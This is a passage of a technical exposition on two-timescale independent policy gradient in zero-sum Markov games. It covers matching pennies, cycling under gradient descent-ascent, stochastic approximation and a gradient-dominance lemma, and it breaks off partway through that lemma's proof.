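# Two-Timescale Independent Policy Gradient in Zero-Sum Games and the Limits of Its Convergence Guarantees

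## Markov games, equilibria and learners that see only their own data

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses the rewards from its actions to improve its behaviour. When two agents learn at once, each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, and methods that provably work for a single agent can fail. In independent policy gradient, each agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in the direction that raises its own reward, and treats the other agent as part of the environment. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if one of two competing agents learns much more slowly than the other, the slow agent's policies come close, on average, to an equilibrium. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues proved convergence in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) for a different scheme,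 in which every agent updates one of its estimates fast and another slowly.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a one-round game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins a penny from player 1 if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Each cell lists player 1's reward, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
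| Player 1: tails | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two rewards always sum to zero, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number. Let $V$ be player 2's expected reward, which player 2 wants to raise and player 1 wants to lower. If player 1 plays heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, then $V(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$. An opponent who notices that a player always picks heads can win every round, and one who notices that a player favours either side can win more than half the rounds on average. The pair $p = q = 1/2$ is the only one at which neither player can gain by changing their own probability.

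A matrix game is any one-round game of this kind. Its payoffs form a matrix $A$, the players choose probability vectors $x$ and $y$, and the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. The expected payoff is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

### Markov games

A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a state that changes with play. In the notation of Daskalakis and colleagues, a two-player zero-sum Markov game has a finite set of states, finite action sets $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$, and a distribution $\rho$ for the starting state. At each step both players observe the state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions $a$ and $b$. The reward $R(s,a,b)$ lies between −1 and 1. Player 1 wants it small and player 2 wants it large. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Whatever the players do, the game stops after each step with probability at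 least $\zeta > 0$.

A policy $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ gives, for every state, a probability distribution over that player's actions. The value function is the expected total reward when the players follow a given pair of policies from state $s$:

$$V_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t,b_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step before the game stops. $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ without a subscript averages this over starting states drawn from $\rho$. The expected number of steps is at most $1/\zeta$, so $V$ lies between $-1/\zeta$ and $1/\zeta$. Matching pennies is the case of one state and $\zeta = 1$.

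Many papers instead let the game run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability of stopping at each step. The factors $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\zeta$ in the bounds therefore both measure the length of the game.

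### Shapley's theorem, equilibrium and the duality gap

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced this model and proved a minimax theorem for it:

$$\min_{\pi_1}\max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \max_{\pi_2}\min_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1,\pi_2) = V^\star.$$

Player 1 does no worse by committing to a policy first, provided it chooses the right one. A pair $(\pi_1^\star,\pi_2^\star)$ that attains $V^\star$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by deviating alone: $V(\pi_1^\star,\pi_2) \le V^\star \le V(\pi_1,\pi_2^\star)$ for all $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$.

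Shapley's argument reduces the Markov game to matrix games, one for each state. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, set it out in the discounted form. Guess a value $v(s)$ for every state. At state $s$ the players then face a matrix game with payoffs

$$Q(s,a,b) = R(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s'),$$

and this matrix game has a value of its own. Put that value in place of $v(s)$ and repeat. Changing the payoffs of a matrix game by at most $\delta$ changes its value by at most $\delta$, and the old guess enters only after multiplication by $\gamma$, so each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$ or more. The guesses converge to the one set of values that the procedure leaves unchanged, and the equilibria of the final matrix games, one per state, make up an equilibrium of the whole. All this requires knowing $R$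 and $P$ and solving for both players together, so it is a way to compute an equilibrium and not something that a player with only its own data could do.

For approximate solutions there are two measures. Daskalakis and colleagues call $\pi_1$ an ε-approximate equilibrium policy if $\max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1,\pi_2) \le V^\star + \varepsilon$, which concerns player 1 alone. The duality gap judges the pair:

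$$\max_{\pi_2'} V(\pi_1,\pi_2') - \min_{\pi_1'} V(\pi_1',\pi_2).$$

The duality gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating alone, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an approximate equilibrium by this gap and splits it at $V^\star$ into one non-negative error for each player. In matching pennies with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the gap is 0.2, and all of it is player 1's error. A theorem that bounds only one player's error therefore does not bound the whole gap.

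### Policy gradient and REINFORCE

A policy gradient method describes a policy by adjustable numbers, its parameters, and moves them in the direction that improves expected reward. In the simplest version, direct parameterisation, the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Player 1, with parameters $x$, steps downhill on $V$, while player 2, with parameters $y$, steps uphill:

$$x \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(x - \eta_x \widehat{\nabla}_x\big), \qquad y \leftarrow \mathcal{P}\big(y + \eta_y \widehat{\nabla}_y\big).$$

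Here $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ are the learning rates, and $\mathcal{P}$ moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The players do not know $R$ or $P$, so they have to estimate the gradient from play. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs one episode, that is, one play-through of the game:

$$\widehat{\nabla}_x = \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_x \log \pi_x(a_t \mid s_t).$$

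The estimator is unbiased. The probability of an episode is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and both players' action probabilities. The gradient of the expected total reward is the expectation of the total reward times the gradient of the logarithm of that product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms for player 1's action probabilities depend on $x$, so the others have gradient zero. Player 1 can therefore estimate its gradient without knowing player 2's actions, even though those actions affect the reward.

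In matching pennies, player 1's estimate is $r/p$ after heads and $-r/(1-p)$ after tails. Its mean is $2(2q-1)$, the derivative of $V$ with respect to $p$. But if $p = 0.01$ and player 1 plays heads, the estimate is 100 or −100. To keep the variance bounded, Daskalakis and colleagues make both players explore. Player 1 picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon_x$ and otherwise follows its parameters, and player 2 does the same.

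### What an independent learner observes

In the protocol of Daskalakis and colleagues, each player chooses a policy before an episode. Afterwards, player 1 sees only the states, its own actions and the rewards, $(s_t,a_t,r_t)$, and player 2 sees only $(s_t,b_t,r_t)$. Each may store only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors, because players with unlimited memory could encode messages in their actions, reconstruct the whole game and solve it privately.

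*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), which studies repeated one-round games, calls a rule uncoupled if a player's strategy depends on its own payoff function and on everyone's past play, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Unlike an independent learner, an uncoupled learner may therefore observe its opponent's play. A radically uncoupled rule uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs it received. Sayin and colleagues extend radically uncoupled learning to Markov games, where the learner also observes the current state. The learner knows neither the reward function nor the transition probabilities, does not know that the game is zero-sum, and may not know that it has an opponent.

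Independence restricts the data each player sees, and strong independence also restricts coordination. Daskalakis and colleagues use the term for independent learning in which the players do not agree in advance on different roles, such as different learning rates or exploration probabilities. Their method is independent but not strongly independent, because the players must agree beforehand on who learns slowly. The method of Sayin and colleagues gives both players the same rule and is radically uncoupled and strongly independent.

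The difficulty for all these learners is that their environment keeps changing. If player 2's policy were fixed, player 1 would face an ordinary single-agent problem, with reward $\sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s) R(s,a,b)$ for action $a$ and transition probabilities averaged over $b$ in the same way, and single-agent theory would apply. When player 2 also learns, both averages change, and player 1's old data no longer reflect its current environment. In matching pennies, heads costs player 1 an average of 0.8 pennies a round when $q = 0.9$ and earns 0.8 when $q = 0.1$. Player 1's own adjustments also cause player 2 to change, and with equal learning rates the two policies can circle the equilibrium forever.

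### Zero-sum, cooperative, potential and general-sum games

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all players share one reward. From here on, each player tries to maximize its own reward.

| Cooperative | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a potential game, players may have different rewards, but when one player alone changes its action, the change in its reward equals the change in a single function $\Phi$, which is the same for all players. An example is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other the ballet.

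| Potential | Boxing | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here $\Phi$ is 2 in both cells where the players meet, 1 where each goes to their own favourite, and 0 in the remaining cell. Every cooperative game is a potential game, with the shared reward as $\Phi$.

A general-sum game has no restriction on the rewards, so the term covers all the other classes. An example that fits none of the narrower classes is a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect or trust.

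| General-sum | Inspect | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Shirk | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

One can check for a potential by going around the four cells, changing one player's choice at a time, and adding up the gains of whoever moved. If $\Phi$ exists, the total must be zero, since the path ends where it began. The total is 0 in either direction for the battle of the sexes. For the employment game it is −5 in one direction and 5 in the other, so that game has no potential.

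A Markov game is zero-sum or cooperative if its rewards are so in every state, but a Markov potential game needs more than a potential game in each state. There must be a function $\Phi$ of the policies such that, from every starting state, when one player switches its policy, its value changes by the same amount as $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues show that this can fail even when every state is a potential game. In their example, player A receives 2 in state 0 and player B receives 2 in state 1, whatever they do, so each state has a constant potential. The state stays the same when the players' actions match and switches when they differ. A wants to be in state 0 and B in state 1, so they play matching pennies over the next state.

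### Average policy, random past policy, last iterate

Suppose learning produces policies $\pi_1^{(1)},\dots,\pi_1^{(N)}$ for player 1, and define the error of $\pi_1$ as $\max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1,\pi_2) - V^\star$. A convergence theorem may bound the error of the average policy, the expected error of a past policy picked uniformly at random, or the error of the last iterate, which is the policy currently in play. In matching pennies, a policy that plays heads with probability $p$ has error $|2p-1|$, and two hypothetical runs of 100 episodes show how the three quantities can differ.

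| Player 1's policies | Average policy | Random past policy | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $p = 0.5$ for 99 episodes, then 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues is of the middle kind, since it bounds the average of the policies' errors. If that average is ε, at most a tenth of the policies can have an error above 10ε. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, list the theorem as "average-iterate" convergence, though that label usually refers to the average policy. They also give a practical reason to want last-iterate results, which is that averaging policies is intractable when they are neural networks.

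For matrix games, averaging is a complete remedy for cycling. Suppose that over $N$ rounds each player does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, falling short by at most $\delta$ per round. Adding the two shortfalls gives

$$\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i V(x^{(i)},y) - \min_{x} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i V(x,y^{(i)}) \le 2\delta.$$

Because $V$ is bilinear, the average of $V(x^{(i)},y)$ over $i$ equals $V(\bar{x},y)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average policy, and the same holds for $\bar{y}$. The left side is therefore the duality gap of the average policies, however much the individual policies oscillate.

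In a Markov game that last step fails, even with a single state. Daskalakis and colleagues use von Neumann's ratio game, $V(x,y) = x^\top R y / x^\top S y$, where $R$ holds the rewards and $S$ the stopping probabilities. Player 1's policy also appears in the denominator because it affects how long the game lasts. Suppose one action costs player 1 a penny and ends the game, while the other costs nothing and ends it with probability 0.1, whatever player 2 does. Player 1's expected cost is 1 penny for always taking the first action, 0 for always taking the second, and $0.5/0.55 \approx 0.91$ for mixing them evenly. If the cost were convex in player 1's policy, the even mix would cost at most 0.5.

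With two states, the average of two optimal policies can be suboptimal. In the first state, player 1 can quit at no cost or continue, which leads to the second state with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the game. In the second state, a good action costs 0, a bad one costs 1, and the game then ends. One policy quits in the first state and would choose the bad action in the second. Another continues and chooses the good action. Both have zero cost. Their state-by-state average continues with probability 0.5 and then, if it reaches the second state, chooses the bad action with probability 0.5, so its expected cost is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Picking one of the two policies at random and following it for the whole episode still has zero cost, so a guarantee for a random past policy remains useful in Markov games.

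## Why equal learning rates cycle and what a rate gap changes

Policy gradient can cycle in matching pennies even if both players know their gradients exactly. Let $u = 2p-1$ and $v = 2q-1$, so that each number is a player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. Both lie between −1 and 1. Player 2's expected reward is $f(u,v) = uv$, and the equilibrium is $u = v = 0$. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, player 1 to lower $f$ and player 2 to raise it, the method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA):

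$$u \leftarrow u - \eta_u v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta_v u.$$

### Gradient steps in matching pennies

Suppose player 1 favours heads, so $u > 0$. Player 2 wins when the pennies match, so it moves towards heads and $v$ rises. Player 1 then loses too often on heads and lowers $u$. When $u$ reaches zero, player 1 is at its equilibrium policy, but its gradient is $v$, which is still positive, so $u$ keeps falling and player 1 starts to favour tails. Player 2 follows, and the same steps repeat with heads and tails swapped.

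Each step also takes the players further out. From $u = 0.5$, $v = 0$, with both learning rates at 0.1, the next two points are $(0.5, 0.05)$ and $(0.495, 0.1)$. Their distances from the equilibrium are 0.5025 and 0.505, up from 0.5. For unequal rates, the convenient measure is a weighted squared distance, $D = \eta_v u^2 + \eta_u v^2$. One step turns it into

$$\eta_v (u - \eta_u v)^2 + \eta_u (v + \eta_v u)^2 = (1 + \eta_u \eta_v)\, D,$$

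because the two terms in $uv$ cancel. The weighted distance $\sqrt{D}$ therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta_u\eta_v}$ at every step, whatever the ratio between the rates. With both rates at 0.1, the distance grows by about 37% in each full turn around the equilibrium. If player 1's rate is 0.001 instead, it grows by about 3%. A rate gap slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

Letting player 2 wait for player 1's update and respond to the new $u$ doesn't help either. One round of these updates is a linear map with determinant 1, so it preserves areas, but a map that brought every starting point to the equilibrium would have to shrink them.

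### The orbit that remains

As the learning rates shrink with their ratio fixed, the steps approach a continuous motion, $du/dt = -\eta_u v$ and $dv/dt = \eta_v u$. This motion conserves $D$, since

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = 2\eta_v u(-\eta_u v) + 2\eta_u v(\eta_v u) = 0.$$

The players therefore travel around an ellipse. At equal rates the ellipse is a circle, the standard example of cycling. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) also uses this example. With a rate gap, the ellipse is narrower in the slow player's direction, $u$, where its width is $\sqrt{\eta_u/\eta_v}$ times its width in $v$.

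The requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 determines which ellipse the players end up on. Let player 1 be the slower player. Discrete steps push play outwards until $v$ reaches an edge, say $v = 1$ with $u$ still positive. Player 2's update would raise $v$ further, but the projection holds it at 1 while player 1 keeps lowering $u$. Player 2 starts to move back only when $u$ passes zero, so play always leaves this edge at $(0,1)$, where $D = \eta_u$. From then on, apart from a slight overshoot due to the discrete steps, play follows the ellipse $\eta_v u^2 + \eta_u v^2 = \eta_u$, which touches the opposite edge at $(0,-1)$. On this ellipse, $|u|$ never exceeds $\sqrt{\eta_u/\eta_v}$, while $v$ still swings between −1 and 1.

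Player 1's error is $|u|$, and by symmetry player 2's is $|v|$. The table gives both, averaged over one turn of the ellipse.

| Player 1's rate | Player 2's rate | Steps per turn | Largest size of $u$ | Player 1's average error | Player 2's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 63 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 630 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | about 6,300 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.64 |

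At a ratio of 1 to 100, player 1's probability of heads stays between 0.45 and 0.55, while player 2's swings between 0 and 1. The duality gap of the current policies is $|u| + |v|$, so it averages at least 0.64 in every row, however extreme the ratio. This is why guarantees that rely on a rate gap between players, such as the theorem of Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, cover only the slow player. Making player 1's error ten times smaller also requires making its learning rate a hundred times smaller, and each cycle then takes ten times as many steps.

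### What the slow player minimizes

The same idea applies to any function $f(x,y)$ that player 1 lowers and player 2 raises. Define

$$\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y),$$

the reward player 1 concedes if its opponent responds as well as possible. The smallest value of $\Phi$ is the min-max value of the game, and the amount by which $\Phi(x)$ exceeds it is player 1's error. If player 2 learns much faster than player 1, it has time to come close to a best response before $x$ has changed much. Daskalakis and colleagues accordingly describe their method as a softened version of a scheme in which player 1 takes gradient steps and player 2 plays a best response each time.

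Player 1 then descends $\Phi$ without having to know that $\Phi$ exists. Suppose player 2 has a single best response $y^\star(x)$. When $x$ changes slightly, the best response shifts too, but $f$ is already at its maximum over $y$, so the shift has no first-order effect on its value. Hence

$$\nabla \Phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y^\star(x)),$$

and the right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient that player 1 estimates from its own rewards. But $\Phi$ depends on $x$ alone. Driving it to its minimum makes player 1's policy safe against every opponent and puts no constraint on what player 2 is playing at the time.

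In matching pennies, $\Phi(u) = |u|$. The best response is $v = 1$ when $u$ is positive and $v = -1$ when $u$ is negative, and at $u = 0$ every $v$ is a best response. If player 2 best-responded instantly, player 1 would move steadily to $u = 0$ and then hop back and forth within $\eta_u$ of it. With $\eta_u = 0.001$ and $\eta_v = 0.1$, the error would then be at most 0.001, but on the ellipse it reaches 0.1 because player 2 lags. Player 2's gradient is $u$, so $v$ changes most slowly when $u$ is near zero, which is when player 2 has to switch sides. If $|u|$ stays at or below $d$ while $v$ falls from 1 to 0, the fall takes at least $1/(\eta_v d)$. Player 1 moves at a speed of order $\eta_u$ during that time, so $d$ is of order $\eta_u/(\eta_v d)$, which gives $d \approx \sqrt{\eta_u/\eta_v}$.

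The lag is harmless if the best response changes gradually with $u$. Suppose player 2 pays a penalty for favouring one side, making the function $uv - \tfrac{c}{2}v^2$ for some $c > 0$. Player 2's best response is now $v = u/c$ when $u$ is small, and $D$ is no longer conserved, because $dD/dt = -2c\,\eta_u\eta_v v^2$. Both players spiral in to the equilibrium, with or without a rate gap. Mourrat notes that the continuous motion also converges at equal rates when $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount in each. A bilinear payoff has no curvature, and Mourrat's counterexample shows that some weaker substitutes for strong curvature still allow cycles.

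### Best responses and cycling in earlier algorithms

Similar cycles appeared decades earlier in algorithms that take the whole game as input, including some for simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon introduced. *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki, 2021) describes two players moving a token along the arrows of a graph. The maximizing player chooses the next move at some vertices, the minimizing player chooses at others, and chance decides at the rest. The maximizing player wins 1 from its opponent if the token reaches a target.

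Condon proved in 1990, as Daskalakis and colleagues recount, that two natural schemes for simple stochastic games can cycle. In one, both players run policy iteration independently, each working out the value of its actions against the opponent's current policy and switching to better ones. In the other, both players switch to a full best response every time. Mutual best responses also cycle in matching pennies, where play goes from heads-heads to tails-heads, tails-tails, heads-tails and back to heads-heads. The two schemes can cycle in simple stochastic games even though every such game, unlike matching pennies, has a pair of optimal policies that involve no randomness.

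Condon also proved that the process converges if only one player runs policy iteration and the other best-responds each time. Auger and colleagues give a short argument for this kind of algorithm. Each policy $\sigma$ of the improving player has a list of numbers recording how often it wins from each vertex against a best response. Each improvement raises at least one number on the list and lowers none, so no policy can repeat. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process must stop, and it stops only at an optimal one. The list plays the same role as $\Phi$, except that the aim is to raise it, because the improving player here is the maximizer. The argument fails if both players switch at once, because each then improves against a policy that the opponent has just abandoned.

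Markov games have a similar history. *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (Bertsekas, 2021) compares two algorithms that both get new policies by solving a matrix game at every state, using the current estimates of the states' values. Hoffman and Karp (1966) then evaluated one player's new policy against a best-responding opponent. This method converges, but it is slow because finding the best response means solving a complete single-agent problem in every round. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak (1969) instead evaluated the two new policies against each other, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. Bertsekas identifies their algorithm as Newton's method applied to Shapley's equations. For a single agent, Newton's method converges from any starting point. With two players, it may not converge, because the equations mix minimization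 and maximization and so may be neither convex nor concave.

The shortcut can loop forever, as Jan van der Wal showed in 1978. Filar and Tolwinski tried to fix this in 1991 by adjusting the size of each Newton step, and published a convergence proof. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, found that the modified algorithm can also loop in small games and can end with an arbitrarily bad policy. They count the 1991 proof among several incorrect convergence proofs in this literature, and they give a corrected algorithm that converges. All these algorithms are given the full rewards and transitions, so missing information cannot explain the loops. Independent learners face the same instability with less information.

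### Two-timescale stochastic approximation

The general theory of coupled fast and slow updates comes from stochastic approximation, the study of methods that solve equations by taking small steps based on noisy measurements. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed two such coupled processes by relating them to a singular differential equation, the limiting case in which one variable moves infinitely faster than the other. In this limit, the slow variable stays constant while the fast one settles, so the fast variable has always settled by the time the slow one moves.

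Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate Borkar's theorem in a convenient form. Let the fast variable $w$ have step sizes $b(n)$ and the slow variable $\theta$ have step sizes $a(n)$. The theorem has conditions of several kinds:

- The ratio $a(n)/b(n)$ goes to zero. Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum, so that the variables can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out.
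- The update directions change at a bounded rate as the variables change, the noise has mean zero and bounded variance, and the variables stay bounded.
- For each fixed $\theta$, the fast variable settles at a point $\lambda(\theta)$, and $\lambda$ itself changes at a bounded rate. If $\lambda(\theta)$ replaces the fast variable, the slow one settles at a point $\theta^\star$.

Under these conditions, both variables converge with probability 1 to $(\theta^\star, \lambda(\theta^\star))$. This is stronger than any result in the table above because it also covers the fast variable.

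Matching pennies fails the condition on $\lambda$ because player 2's best response jumps from −1 to 1 as $u$ passes zero, and the conclusion fails too. The step sizes $a(n) = 1/n$ and $b(n) = n^{-2/3}$ satisfy every step-size condition. In the continuous approximation, once play has reached the edge, the ellipse narrows as $a(n)/b(n)$ falls. The slow player's error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/6}$, to about 0.1 after a million steps, while player 2 keeps swinging between always heads and always tails. With the penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}v^2$, player 2's best response is $u/c$ near the equilibrium, and both players converge.

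Heusel and colleagues applied the theorem to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces artificial images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Training these two opponents often leads to oscillation. Heusel and colleagues gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates, reasoning that if the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can keep up. They proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, at which neither network can gain by a small change to its own parameters. The proof assumes that the discriminator settles for each fixed generator, as in the third condition above. They suggest ensuring this with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that works much like the penalty on $v$.

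In Heusel and colleagues' experiments, separate learning rates gave better results than conventional training on four image datasets and one text dataset. These results support tuning the two rates separately more strongly than they support the slow-generator explanation. Heusel and colleagues point out that learning rates do not translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other, and that a generator may leave the discriminator undisturbed even when it has the larger learning rate.

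*Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) improves the guaranteed mean squared error after $k$ steps from order $k^{-2/3}$ to order $1/k$ by averaging the noisy measurements before using them. The analysis requires a strong form of stability in both variables, which the bilinear payoff of matching pennies does not have. Doan also notes that the analysis does not carry over directly to policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games, where the objective is neither convex nor concave.

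### Two meanings of "two-timescale"

Doan lists both GDA and the decentralized Q-learning of Sayin and colleagues as applications of two-timescale methods. The rate gap in GDA can be between the players, while in decentralized Q-learning it is between two estimates that each player keeps.

A gap between one player's own learning rates makes sense even without an opponent. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) analyses a single agent in which a critic estimates how good the current policy is and an actor uses those estimates to improve it. The critic learns faster, so its estimates are nearly up to date whenever the actor uses them. In the Q-learning scheme, each player quickly updates its estimates of the values of its own actions and slowly updates its estimates of state values.

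| | Rate gap across players | Rate gap within each player |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One player's policy | Each player's estimates of its own actions (Q-learning), or its critic (actor-critic) |
| Slow | The other player's policy | Each player's estimates of the states (Q-learning), or its policy (actor-critic) |
| Roles | The players must agree on who is slow | Both players can follow the same rule |
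| Example | Daskalakis and colleagues | Sayin and colleagues |

A rate gap between each player's critic and actor does not create a rate gap between the two players. Suppose both players in matching pennies use a fast critic and a slow actor, and the two actors learn at equal rates. If the critics become perfectly accurate, each actor receives its exact gradient. The actors then take the same equal-rate GDA steps as at the start of this section, and they circle the equilibrium.

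## Gradient dominance in Markov games

A slow player 1 that faces a nearly best-responding opponent follows the gradient of $\Phi(x) = \max_y V(x,y)$, where $V(x,y)$ means $V(\pi_x,\pi_y)$. Gradient steps lead only to a stationary point, where no small change of policy helps. If $V$ were convex in player 1's policy and concave in player 2's, as in a matrix game, a stationary point would be an equilibrium. In a Markov game, $V$ generally has neither property, so a convergence proof needs another one.

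### Why the value function is neither convex nor concave

The value of a Markov game can depend on the product of a player's action probabilities in different states. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a single agent that must make the right choice in two states in a row to earn a reward. To turn this into a game, suppose player 1 moves right in the first state with probability $p$, and otherwise the game ends. Moving right leads to the second state with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the game. In the second state, player 1 moves up with probability $q$, which wins it a penny, and the game ends whether or not it moves up. Player 2's actions have no effect. Starting from the first state, $V = -0.8\,pq$, which player 1 wants to minimize.

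| $(p,q)$ | $V$ at the two ends | Average of the ends | $V$ at the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | −0.45 and −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ | −0.15 and −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

$V$ is neither convex nor concave in player 1's policy, because its value at a midpoint is above the average of its values at the two ends in one case and below it in another. Giving player 2 the same two choices and the opposite reward shows that $V$ need not be concave in player 2's policy either.

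The example also has a bad stationary point. At $p = q = 0$, both derivatives, $-0.8q$ and $-0.8p$, are zero, yet player 1 could win 0.8 pennies by changing both probabilities to 1, though changing only one doesn't help. If the game sometimes starts in the second state, this point is no longer stationary, because player 1 then has a reason to raise $q$, and after that to raise $p$.

### The lemma

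Gradient dominance means that a player's distance from its best response is at most a constant times the improvement that its gradient still promises. For player 1, that promised improvement is

$$G_1(x,y) = \max_{\bar{x}} \,\langle \nabla_x V(x,y),\, x - \bar{x}\rangle,$$

the largest drop in $V$ that a straight-line extrapolation predicts for a move from $x$ to any other policy $\bar{x}$. It is zero exactly when $x$ is stationary. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that

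$$V(\pi_x,\pi_y) - \min_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1,\pi_y) \;\le\; C\left(\frac{G_1(x,y)}{\zeta} + \frac{2\varepsilon_x}{\zeta^3}\right).$$

The left side is player 1's regret, the amount it could gain by switching to a best response. The term with $\varepsilon_x$ accounts for exploration, since a player that acts at random with probability $\varepsilon_x$ cannot play a best response exactly. The factor $C$ is a mismatch coefficient, equal to the largest value of $d(s)/\rho(s)$ over all states, where $d(s)$ is the share of all visits that fall on state $s$ when player 1 plays a best response to $\pi_y$. If there are several best responses, $C$ uses the one that makes this largest value smallest. The same bound holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged.

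### The proof

We first fix player 2's policy and ignore exploration. Let $n(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ per episode when player 1 plays $x$, and $n^\star(s)$ the expected number when it plays a best response $\pi_1^\star$. Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be the expected total reward if player 1 takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to $x$, averaged over player 2's actions. Player 1's gain from this single deviation is $g(s,a) = V_s(\pi_x,\pi_y) - \bar{Q}(s,a)$.

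**Performance difference.** The regret is the sum of these one-step gains along the path of the best response:

$$V(\pi_x,\pi_y) - V(\pi_1^\star,\pi_y) = \sum_s n^\star(s) \sum_a \pi_1^\star(a \mid s)\, g(s,a).$$

To see this, let player 1 follow $\pi_1^\star$ for the first $k$ steps and $x$ afterwards. Raising $k$ by one changes its behaviour at a single step and lowers $V$ by the average gain in the state at that step. Summing these changes from $k = 0$ onwards gives the total decrease in $V$ when player 1 switches from $x$ to $\pi_1^\star$, with the gain in each state counted as often as $\pi_1^\star$ visits it. Kakade and Langford proved this identity for single agents in 2002.

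**Change of state distribution.** Player 1's gradient depends on the states it visits now, and not on those it would visit under $\pi_1^\star$. Let $g^\star(s) = \max_a g(s,a)$. This is never negative, because the gains average to zero under $x$ itself. Therefore

$$\sum_s n^\star(s) \sum_a \pi_1^\star(a \mid s)\, g(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_s n^\star(s)\, g^\star(s) \;\le\; \left(\max_s \frac{n^\star(s)}{n(s)}\right) \sum_s n(s)\, g^\star(s).$$

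**Match with the gradient.** The derivative of $V$ with respect to the probability $x(a \mid s)$ is $n(s)\,\bar{Q}(s,a)$. The best single deviation in each state is also the best choice of $\bar{x}$ in that state, so

$$\sum_s n(s)\, g^\star(s) = \max_{\bar{x}} \sum_{s} n(s) \sum_a \big(x(a \mid s) - \bar{x}(a \mid s)\big)\,\bar{Q}(s,a) = G_1(x,y).$$

We still need to bound the ratio of visits, $n^\star(s)/n(s)$. Starting in a state counts as a visit, so $n(s) \ge \rho(s)$. An episode lasts at most $1/\zeta$ steps on average, so $n^\star(s) \le d(s)/\zeta$. The ratio is therefore at most $C/\zeta$.

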